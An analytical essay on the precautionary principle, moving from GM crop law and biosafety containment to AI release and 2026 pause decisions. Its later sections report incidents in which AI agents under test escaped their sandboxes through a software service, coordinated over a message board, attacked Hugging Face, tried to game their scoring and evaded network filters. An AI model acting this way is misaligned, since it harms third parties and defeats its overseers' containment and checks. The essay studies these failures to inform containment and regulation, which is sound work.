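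In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the precautionary principle allows a country to suspend a food before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but not on the basis of a purely hypothetical risk. Monsanto and other companies were selling maize flour and similar foods under a simplified procedure because British assessors had found them substantially equivalent to ordinary food. In 2000 an Italian institute detected traces of protein from the maize's inserted genes in the foods. The institute saw no risk to health, but Italian scientific bodies disagreed, and the government suspended sales.

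| Version | What triggers action | What follows | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures | Not specified |
| Wingspread, 1998 | A threat of any harm to health or the environment | Precautionary measures, after a look at the alternatives | The proponent shows that the activity is safe |
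| European Commission, 2000 | A dangerous effect that scientists have identified but can't fully assess | A political choice, which may be to do nothing | Decided case by case |
| European Court of Justice, 2003 | Specific evidence of a potential risk, from as full an assessment as the data allow | A temporary national restriction | The government shows that a specific risk may exist |

Under the Wingspread statement, Monsanto would have had to show that the protein in its flour was harmless. Under the Rio Declaration, Italy would have had to argue that the traces threatened serious damage, which would have been hard because its own institute saw no danger. The court placed the burden of proof on Italy but made it fairly light, partly because the simplified procedure had involved little safety analysis and partly because the suspension was temporary.

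Critics often object that precaution reverses the burden of proof, as the Wingspread statement does. In the EU, makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives have to prove safety before sale, but EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that the authorities can't extend this requirement to all products. According to EPRS, most experts think the principle requires neither bans nor a reversed burden of proof.

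### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, want to apply precaution to far fewer risks but make it almost absolute for those. Nassim Taleb is a former options trader who writes about rare, extreme events. The argument borrows from the mathematics of gambling, in which "ruin" means that a player has lost everything and can't return to the game. It has six premises:

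1. Some harms would be ruin for everyone, because they would spread through a whole system and nobody could reverse them. A loss that lasts for ever has an effectively infinite cost, so no benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it.
2. Small chances of ruin add up, and anyone who keeps taking them will eventually be ruined.
3. Experience can't give a warning in time. Someone who has survived Russian roulette has not shown that the game is safe.
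4. Scientists can still work out whether harm could spread, by studying how connected a system is, even if they can't say what the harm would be.
5. GMOs can cause harm that spreads. They cross with wild plants, and a few GM crops dominate the food supply. In 2014 almost 90% of American maize and 94% of American soybeans were GM.
6. Traditional breeding is safer because it makes small, local changes, and harmful variants die out. Genetic engineers make bigger changes, which farmers then plant over huge areas.

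Taleb and colleagues conclude that governments should severely limit GMOs unless developers can show with near-certainty that the organisms are safe. Their position on nuclear power is less strict. A reactor accident can be terrible, but its effects are mostly local and well studied, so a government can weigh the costs and benefits as long as the amount of nuclear power is small.

The premise that small chances add up is correct under certain conditions. If each exposure has the same independent chance *p* of causing ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is

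1 − (1 − p)^n.

If *p*, the chance of ruin from each exposure, is one in 10,000, the total chance is about 10% after 1,000 exposures and 63% after 10,000. It approaches certainty only if the danger stops shrinking. If people learned enough from each exposure to make the next half as dangerous, the total chance would never exceed one in 5,000. The total risk therefore depends heavily on whether developers and regulators get better at avoiding ruin.

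The premise that ruin is infinitely harmful can also count against banning GM crops. Suppose there is a tiny chance that a ban would lead to ruin, perhaps because a disease destroys a staple crop that only genetic engineering could have saved. Allowing and banning GM crops would then both have infinite expected harm, so comparing the two can't show which is better. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the argument from famine as deceitful, since they blame hunger mainly on bad economic and agricultural policy. They may be right about hunger today, but by their own reasoning even a very small chance of future ruin should count. They also treat some risks as practically zero, because life has survived trillions of natural variations. This is sensible, but somebody still has to judge which small chances are real.

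The contrast with traditional breeding is probably the paper's weakest premise. One of its examples is the Irish potato famine, which involved a conventional crop. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the country's hybrids shared a trait that breeders had introduced without genetic engineering. Seed companies switched to other varieties, and the harvest recovered the next year. Uniformity was the main problem in both cases, and GM crops are only one way to create it. Taleb and colleagues agree that uniformity is dangerous in itself, but argue that genetic engineering dramatically increases the danger.

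"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" also replies to biologists who question whether risk analysts have the expertise to judge GMOs. It argues that a person can calculate the odds at roulette without being a carpenter. But those odds are only right if the wheel is sound, and someone has to inspect it. Similarly, whether an engineered gene will spread through wild plants or die out depends on the biology of the plants, so probability theory alone can't answer the question.

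### What twenty years of GM crops can show

The most thorough check on these fears was *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It reviewed about 900 publications covering two decades of commercial growing and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was riskier than food from conventional ones. It also compared health records from the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with records from the United Kingdom and western Europe, where they had eaten much less. Long-term patterns in cancer, obesity, kidney disease, autism and food allergies showed no sign of harm from GM food.

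The committee found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had damaged the environment. Genes had passed from some crops to wild relatives, but nobody had demonstrated a harmful effect. The committee did find one serious agricultural problem, which was that insects and weeds evolved resistance where farmers relied too heavily on one insecticidal trait or one weedkiller.

These findings are strong evidence against common harms that appear within a few years, because hundreds of millions of people had eaten the food. They are weaker evidence against rare or slow effects, which comparisons between whole populations can miss. The committee acknowledged that any new food, GM or not, might have subtle effects that careful study doesn't detect.

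A clean record is much weaker evidence against the possibility of ruin. Suppose GM crops had a constant chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Twenty years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 14% (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Almost everyone thinks the chance is lower than that, but because of what they know about crops, not because of the clean record. Taleb and colleagues are therefore right that the absence of a catastrophe proves little by itself.

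The review still weakens their argument in one respect. They treat the spread of engineered genes as the route to system-wide harm, but some spread had already happened without any harm that researchers could find. However, most of the crops in the review were engineered only to tolerate weedkillers or resist insects, so we can learn little from the results about an organism designed to spread through a wild population.

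### Sunstein's objection and his exception

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because almost every choice creates some risk. For example, a GM crop that needs less insecticide may have unknown effects on wild plants if a government allows it, but farm workers will go on breathing more spray if the government bans it. A rule against taking uncertain risks forbids both choices. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote his conclusion that the principle forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Sunstein thinks people miss this because they concentrate on one frightening risk and overlook the risks of avoiding it.

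His objection is strong against a rule that addresses only the proposed activity, but much weaker against the Commission's version, which requires politicians to examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting.

Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. For these he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators would allow a large margin of safety and choose the cheapest measures that achieve it. Taleb and colleagues criticise him for failing to separate local harm from global ruin, but his exception makes much the same distinction. They still disagree about cost, because Sunstein wants regulators to consider what precautions cost and whether they create new dangers, while Taleb and colleagues think almost any cost is worth paying to avoid ruin.

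### The EU's moratorium and the WTO

Regulators have often applied precaution in a less orderly way than the Commission's guidelines describe. The EU approved no new GM crops or foods under its main GMO law between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law had suspended approvals. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg cited the precautionary principle and declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GMOs. The five had enough votes to obstruct decisions, and applications stalled.

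The moratorium fell short of the Commission's own standards for precaution. The Commission's guidelines, published during the moratorium, call for transparent decisions, scientific evaluation and measures that change with the evidence. But companies with pending applications had no formal decision to challenge and no list of the studies they still had to supply. The moratorium did give the EU time to write stricter laws, which supporters saw as its purpose.

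The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the moratorium in 2003. A WTO agreement on food safety and plant and animal health lets a country restrict a product provisionally when scientific evidence is insufficient, but the country must then seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in approvals. It also ruled against nine bans by individual countries, including Italy's, because the governments hadn't based them on proper risk assessments, even though there was enough evidence to do such assessments.

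The panel's ruling was mainly about procedure. A government may be cautious, but it has to assess the risk and reach a decision. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could have strict approval rules. It also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was part of general international law, noting that no international court had yet authoritatively ruled that it was.

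### The Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, governs trade in living modified organisms. Article 10(6) allows an importing country to make a decision about an organism, including refusing it, without scientific certainty about its potential harm to biodiversity. Article 11(8) has a similar clause for organisms intended for food, animal feed or processing. The importing country can also require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment.

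This is a permission, so an importing country may still accept the organism. It is most useful to a country with few specialists, which would otherwise have to choose between accepting a seed it can't assess and facing a complaint that it had no proof of danger. The EU tried to rely on the protocol in the WTO case, but the panel wasn't required to apply it because none of the three complaining countries had joined it.

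### Golden Rice

Precaution can also cause harm by delaying something useful. Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists announced it in 2000 as a way to reduce vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children in poor countries. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting, but a court there revoked the permit in April 2024, citing the precautionary principle and a lack of scientific certainty.

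The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade of delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone. They assumed that the rice was ready in the early 2000s. But the original rice contained little beta-carotene, and scientists didn't report a much richer version until 2005. Later field trials in the Philippines produced disappointing yields. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover found little support in 2016 for blaming activists for the delay, because breeders still hadn't produced a variety that farmers would want.

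Regulation probably caused part of the delay, since the rules that slowed approval also made field trials and breeding harder. Taleb and colleagues reply that vitamin supplements and fortified food can deal with the deficiency without a new ecological risk. That comparison is fair where such programmes reach the children who need them, but elsewhere waiting harms people who had no part in the decision.

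### A legal duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle gives governments a legal duty to act on the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They claim that precaution is a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and EU court rulings that applied it to public health. They also argue that AI meets the Rio threshold because many experts fear irreversible damage, even though others disagree.

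Next, Druzin and colleagues have to show that the principle requires action instead of merely permitting it. Their best support is a 2011 opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that countries sponsoring mining companies must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Finally, they turn to the right to life in human rights law, which requires governments to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats that cause harm abroad. Human rights courts can hear complaints, so the argument could be brought before a court.

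The weakest part of Druzin and colleagues' argument is the claim that precaution is already a general legal duty outside environmental law. They fairly cite the WTO panel's doubts and a scholar who thinks the principle covers only the environment. They also acknowledge that a reversed burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. Yet they say governments shouldn't authorise AI products until developers fully understand the potential adverse effects. Nobody can meet that standard for a general-purpose model, so it would amount to a ban.

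Another difficulty is that Druzin and colleagues rely heavily on warnings and surveys of researchers. In the Italian maize case, the European Court of Justice required specific evidence from a risk assessment rather than general alarm. A court applying the same test to AI would probably give more weight to a documented case of a model breaking out of its restrictions than to a survey. Even a successful claim would establish only that governments must do something, because Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others.

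Opponents answer that governments should wait. The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, thinks regulators should postpone rules on existential risk until they know more, because he considers AI's benefits certain and the danger speculative. Waiting is more reasonable for hosted models than for open weights, because nobody can recall released weights once regulators know more.

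### Should precaution apply to the technology or its uses?

In *Accountability of Generative AI*, Nakao (2025) considers what follows if nobody can ever fully explain how a generative AI system produces its outputs. People could then ban such systems or use them as "artificially created nature", something that humans made but don't entirely understand. Societies already rely on many natural processes that scientists can't fully explain. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieved pain.

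Nakao recommends the precautionary principle for risks of this kind and gives two examples. If people and wildlife near a chemical plant start to fall ill, the operator should stop production at once, even without scientific proof of the cause. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Nakao doesn't decide which model suits AI, and thinks ordinary citizens should help choose through citizens' juries and similar meetings.

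A chemical plant is a reasonable model for a hosted AI system because the provider can switch the system off. Open-weight models, like medicines, need the evidence before release.

Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation, opposes applying precaution to AI as a whole and would regulate applications case by case. In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (AEI, 2024), she argues that current AI rules, including the EU AI Act, use risk-management methods designed for older systems that analyse large data sets. She thinks these methods don't suit large language models, which work differently.

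Her follow-up, the AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), compares such rules with Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required someone with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-powered road vehicle. This kept vehicles to walking pace and, Howell argues, left the public unprepared for faster traffic when Parliament repealed the rule in 1896. She gives no figures for the accidents that followed, but she is right that people learn to manage a technology partly by using it, and that a very cautious rule can prevent this.

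People can learn from an accident only if somebody can recover from it. A crash caused by bad driving hurts the people nearby, but other drivers can learn from it. Taleb and colleagues accept this kind of trial and error, and object only when one mistake could spread to the entire system. Howell's approach therefore suits a hiring tool or a medical note-taker better than a model that might help someone start a pandemic. Nakao raises a related problem, that assessing applications case by case can miss the general risks of the technology they share.

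### The pauses of 2026

In March 2023, industry leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI, but developers carried on. In 2026, companies did pause some work after particular incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then suspended one type of training for its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned run of that type until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

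Dario Amodei made the wider call in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation between governments. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said he would never "stifle" AI.

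Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI was pausing training of its latest models after further incidents in which its agents had got around internet restrictions or probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and has since released GPT-6.2.

These pauses are closer to the temporary suspension that the European Court of Justice allowed than to the near-total limits that Taleb and colleagues want. The pauses followed specific evidence, covered particular activities and were meant to end when safeguards improved. But each company judged the evidence about its own models and decided when to resume. Unlike Italy, which had to defend its suspension in court, OpenAI had no obligation to show anyone that its pause was long enough.

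A company that pauses alone also risks falling behind its competitors. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under the ruin argument, a competitor's recklessness doesn't justify taking the same chance, because two companies taking it are more dangerous than one. Anthropic could answer that pausing alone may achieve little if a less careful company takes the lead. A rule that bound every company would avoid this problem, at least within one country. The EU's moratorium, despite its faults, applied to every company that wanted to sell new GM seed there.

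### Does the ruin argument fit AI?

The answer depends on the kind of release.

| Premise | Hosted model | Open weights | Self-propagating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reverse the release | False while the provider keeps control | True | Possibly true, if copies spread faster than people can remove them |
| Harm could spread through a whole system | Possible | Possible, with fewer safeguards | Most plausible |
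| Small chances add up | Yes, but the provider can reduce them | Yes, unless outside defences improve | Yes, and each copy may create more |
| Evidence comes too late | Often false | True for evidence that appears only after publication | Possibly true |

A release can be irreversible without causing irreversible harm. Thousands of old open-weight models will probably exist for decades, but most of them can't do anything catastrophic. A reversible release can also cause irreversible harm, since withdrawing a hosted model won't stop a disease it has already helped someone create. The ruin argument applies only to harm that spreads and can't be undone, so a model's capabilities matter at least as much as how the developer releases it.

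One argument against GM crops applies better to AI than to plants. Taleb and colleagues observe that a natural mutation almost never becomes common immediately, which gives the environment time to eliminate harmful ones. An AI provider can release a new model to hundreds of millions of users in a day, exposing them all to the same flaws. Taleb and colleagues recommend spreading risk among many different sources. By that reasoning, a variety of models should be safer than one that everybody depends on. This advice could backfire for dangerous capabilities, because each additional model that has them gives people another opportunity to misuse them.

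The case for precaution is strongest for self-propagating AI that is hard to remove and capable of serious harm, because a developer might get only one chance to contain it. It is weaker for open weights, where harm usually depends on what a user does and better defences can reduce the danger. For most hosted models, ordinary risk management is enough if the developer has tested for the few capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe and can keep the weights secure.

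A ban is only one response, even where the argument is strongest. Taleb and colleagues also recommend barriers that keep a failure local, so that people can experiment without endangering everyone else. An AI developer could run agents on isolated computers and give them no passwords or payment accounts they could use to obtain more machines. These barriers would need testing too, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another when they coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

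## Releasing in steps: laboratory containment, field trials and limited access

Biologists have worked behind barriers of this kind since the 1970s, and GMO law has a rule for when to remove them. Under the step-by-step principle in the preamble to the EU's 2001 directive, a developer reduces containment and enlarges the release gradually, taking each step only if evidence from the previous one supports it. A new crop normally goes from the laboratory to a greenhouse, then to small plots, larger trials and finally farms, so a mistake at an early stage should be small enough to clean up.

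### Asilomar

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause cancer. Many leading researchers stopped such experiments, and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked everyone else to stop until the hazards were clearer. According to Vermeer, all university and industry laboratories observed the pause.

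In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. Joining DNA from harmless bacteria required little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier combinations required sealed rooms and filtered air. They put off the most dangerous experiments.

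The delegates also wanted biological containment, which means using organisms that can't survive outside the laboratory. Scientists soon developed a strain of *E. coli* that couldn't build its cell wall without a chemical the laboratory supplied, so it would die if a technician carried it out on a sleeve.

The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976, and at first prohibited any deliberate release. It relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents didn't happen. The first authorised outdoor test of engineered bacteria in the United States took place on a Californian strawberry patch in 1987, 12 years after the conference.

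Asilomar worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and many of them depended on public grants, to which the government could attach conditions. Voluntary restraint has been less reliable since. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about the work and hadn't stopped it.

### Four levels of laboratory

Modern laboratories match containment to risk with four biosafety levels.

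| Level | Typical organism | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, lab coats, a door that closes |
| 2 | *Salmonella*, which causes food poisoning | Restricted access, and cabinets for work that creates spray |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium, which spreads through the air | Two sets of doors and air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Marburg virus, which is often fatal and has no approved treatment | Sealed rooms, filtered exhaust, and suits with their own air supply |

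The containment level depends on the procedure as well as the organism, since growing a large culture is riskier than looking at a slide. If too little is known about a microbe, staff choose stricter precautions than it may need. The US manual that describes the levels is advisory, although funders and regulators often require laboratories to follow it. Under the manual, level 3 laboratories should check every year that the airflow and other barriers still work.

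These checks matter because containment often fails in parts of a building that people don't consider dangerous. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-security site at Pirbright in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains.

### Separate consents for trials and for sale

The EU's 2001 directive on GMO releases requires one consent for a field trial and another for sale. A national authority normally decides on a trial within 90 days, and the developer must report the results. Consent for sale covers the whole EU, so other member countries can object. This consent lasts at most ten years at a time and comes with a monitoring plan. According to the preamble, nobody should sell a GMO without first testing it satisfactorily in the ecosystems it could affect. Most GM food crops now go through a separate, more centralised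 procedure, but they still need field data.

Field trials take place outside the laboratory's walls, so permits require other measures to keep the plants from spreading. The grower may have to keep the plot a set distance from related crops, use sterile plants or remove the flowers before they shed pollen. After the trial, the grower destroys any plant material the researchers don't need and returns in later seasons to pull up plants that sprout from dropped seed.

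The last condition is easy to neglect. In 2002 American inspectors found maize engineered to make a pig vaccine growing in a Nebraska soybean field where the company ProdiGene had tested it the year before. Soybeans from the field had already gone into storage with other soybeans, and the government had about 500,000 bushels destroyed.

Releasing in steps works poorly for a gene drive, because a gene that spreads itself through a wild population may turn a small trial into a large release.

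### The grass that left the trial

Golf courses use creeping bentgrass for putting greens. In the 1990s Scotts, a garden-products company, and Monsanto engineered a version that survives glyphosate, so greenkeepers could spray weeds without killing the grass. High Country News reports that Scotts ran dozens of field trials to show that the grass differed from ordinary bentgrass only in its resistance. In 2003 the companies asked the USDA to deregulate the grass.

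By then, farmers had planted about 400 acres of it in Jefferson County, Oregon, to produce seed for sale. They also grew 80 acres in Idaho. The Oregon fields stood in an irrigated patch of desert, far from the state's main grass-seed farms, inside a control area of 4,500 hectares. The grass was still legally under test, and Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University, says she warned the USDA that planting on this scale effectively deregulated it. Bentgrass lives for years, has tiny seeds, spreads its pollen on the wind and crosses with wild relatives, several of which grew nearby.

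In August 2003 two windstorms blew seed out of the control area. Pollen had also escaped. In *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass*, Watrud, Lee and colleagues (2004) reported finding the engineered gene in seedlings from 75 of the 138 bentgrass plants they had set out to catch pollen, and from 29 of 69 plants already growing in the area. The pollen had travelled up to 21 kilometres. Times Higher Education (2004) reported that this was probably a record for any GM crop.

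The growers removed the Oregon fields after the 2003 harvest, and Scotts tried to remove the plants that had escaped. *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization* (Zapiola and Mallory-Smith, 2017) reports that in 2006, 62% of the bentgrass plants tested along canals, ditches and roads carried the gene. Pollen alone could not have caused this, because in every year fewer than 3% of the seedlings from ordinary plants had picked up the gene. Escaped seed probably contributed far more, as did the spraying of glyphosate along the ditches, which killed ordinary bentgrass and left the engineered plants with more room.

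The USDA fined Scotts $500,000 in 2007, the most it could. But a 2005 audit had found serious faults in the department's own supervision of trials. The department didn't track where companies planted them or review the plans for containing them.

In 2010 landowners in Malheur County, Oregon, found the grass in their irrigation ditches. It had crossed the Snake River from the old Idaho fields. The USDA still deregulated it in January 2017, because the department's plant-pest rules did not allow it to refuse a plant for being a weed. Scotts had promised not to sell the grass, and in return the department released the company from paying for the clean-up after 2018, which reportedly cost $250,000 a year.

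Scotts' crews had made some progress by then. Blue Mountain Eagle's *Where uncertainty grows* gives the company's spring 2016 count as 424 plants in Malheur County and 441 in Jefferson County, and Ellis (2018) reported that Scotts claimed a large decline in Malheur. But the grass was still growing wild in all three counties in 2018, and High Country News found nobody who thought it could be eradicated. It clogs ditches and has formed resistant hybrids that crews may not recognise, though it hasn't caused the catastrophe some opponents predicted.

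The early trials tested whether the new grass behaved like ordinary bentgrass. They could not show how far it would spread from a 400-acre planting, and Zapiola and Mallory-Smith note that most studies of gene flow are too small to measure this. The companies therefore planted the 400 acres, their largest step, without the evidence that mattered most.

### Staged release of AI models

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive text, so in February it published only a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

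The staged release of GPT-2 differed from a field trial. A crop stays the same as it moves from plot to farm, and only the exposure grows. OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 at each step, which increased the hazard because larger versions wrote better. Experience with a small version was therefore weak evidence about the next. OpenAI also could not take back weights it had released. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own model of the same size as the largest GPT-2, three months before OpenAI released that version.

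In 2023 Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what a search engine could provide. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic promised much stronger protections for them. The levels are a voluntary commitment. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, much as a laboratory takes extra care with an unfamiliar microbe.

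AI safety levels resemble biosafety levels less at the top of the scale. Fewer people handle an organism as its biosafety level rises, and the most dangerous organisms, such as Marburg virus, are not sold to the public. Anthropic, by contrast, put Claude Opus 4 on sale the day it announced the ASL-3 protections. Those protections combined security against theft of the model's weights with filters on what customers could obtain, and only the security resembles a biosafety laboratory. One security measure limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the large weight files. This is probably the closest software equivalent to the isolation distance around a field trial.

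In 2026 several developers initially limited access to their most powerful models. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and, in its launch announcement, promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September.

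These releases are closer to field trials than GPT-2's was, because the weights can stay the same while access widens, and the provider can still withdraw the model. But a few days is very little time to gather evidence for the next step. Developers also choose vetted users who seem unlikely to misuse a model, so those users' good behavior reveals little about what other people will do. In cybersecurity, restricted access also gives defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same help.

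### Escapes from AI tests in 2026

Restricting customers' access to a model doesn't contain it while it is still being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an AI agent to exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes could still reach an internal service that supplied them with software. Agents used this service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face.

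Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents sent some 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

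Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it. They worried that the scoring program would detect this, and the investigators found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so the worry was mistaken and the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

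OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. The first message appeared on 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software service. Security staff closed one route, rebuilt the service and let testing resume, but the leaders in charge didn't know how significant the message board was. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. OpenAI didn't connect the agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after its peak.

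The tests also ran without many of the safeguards around OpenAI's public products. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also reports that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one. The outside investigators could not check how well the safeguards work because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for investigators to have much deeper access, including the ability to run the models and reproduce the behavior themselves.

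The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed that summer happened for a simpler reason. Staff had set up the tests wrongly, in some cases as early as April. A malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI's tighter controls also proved incomplete. An agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

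### Where fields and networks differ

Distance gave the Oregon farmers some protection, but not enough. Pollen thins out as it travels, and only about 1% of bentgrass pollen is still viable two hours after release. But a message from a sandbox arrives intact no matter how far away the server is. A developer therefore can't make a digital test safer by putting more physical distance around it, and one open connection may be enough for an escape.

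Biologists can use the wind and the size of the field to estimate how much pollen will escape, because plants don't look for ways around the precautions. OpenAI's agents found new routes after the security team closed an old one, and they shared what they found. An average leakage rate is of little use against agents that keep trying, because they need to succeed only once.

Small trials also miss rare failures, which matter more for a product with an enormous number of users. Suppose a hosted model gives seriously dangerous help in one conversation in a million. The chance that a trial of 10,000 conversations would reveal this is

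1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

If the public then had 100 million conversations a day with the model, the failure would occur about 100 times a day. The number could be higher, because some users would look for ways to cause the failure and publish the ones that worked.

### What AI developers can borrow

Evidence from each stage is still useful if developers are realistic about what that stage can show. Before a limited release, a developer could write down which results would stop the next step and how much use it needs to observe before taking that step. OpenAI did something similar after the July attack, when it used smaller training runs to check the models' behavior and its safeguards before going ahead with its largest run.

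Developers can also inspect their containment, as laboratories do. OpenAI now plans to have its models attack its isolation barriers continuously to find weaknesses. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These are sensible changes, but OpenAI would be inspecting its own work. An outside inspector might be quicker to notice when a supporting system is part of the barrier, as the software service at OpenAI and the drains at Pirbright turned out to be.

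Biological containment also has a rough equivalent in how models are trained. OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Some agents refused to join the July attack, which suggests that training can help. But it is less dependable than the weakening of *E. coli*. The bacterium died without its nutrient, whereas one agent in July went ahead despite its doubts after another agent gave it permission.

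AI law could borrow most from the rules on contained use. The model that caused most of the damage in July was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that applied only on release would not have covered it. In the EU, a laboratory must notify the authorities before first using its premises for GMO work, and must report accidents immediately. A similar reporting duty for AI might have brought in outsiders after the crash on 4 July, but only if OpenAI had recognised it as a containment failure.

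## Releases that last: persistent chemicals and downloadable model weights

Containment and field trials make harmful products less likely to reach the public, but some still do. The damage they do depends partly on how long they last. Banning a chemical that breaks down in two days ends most of the exposure within weeks. When a chemical lasts for decades, people may still be drinking it long after the factory that made it has closed.

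### Why persistence counts as a danger

Risk assessors usually treat persistence, or how slowly a chemical breaks down, as part of exposure, along with how much of the chemical factories emit and where. In *Is Persistence a Hazard?*, Scheringer and Cousins (2026) argue that it is a hazard in its own right. Persistence and toxicity both depend on a chemical's molecular structure, so a factory can't change them by fitting a better filter.

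Persistence matters most when scientists discover a harm late, as can happen when nobody has thought to test for it. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had measured chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the air, concluded that they posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later, two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Governments eventually agreed to phase them out, but *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* (Cousins, Ng and colleagues, 2019) notes that the ozone layer takes decades to recover.

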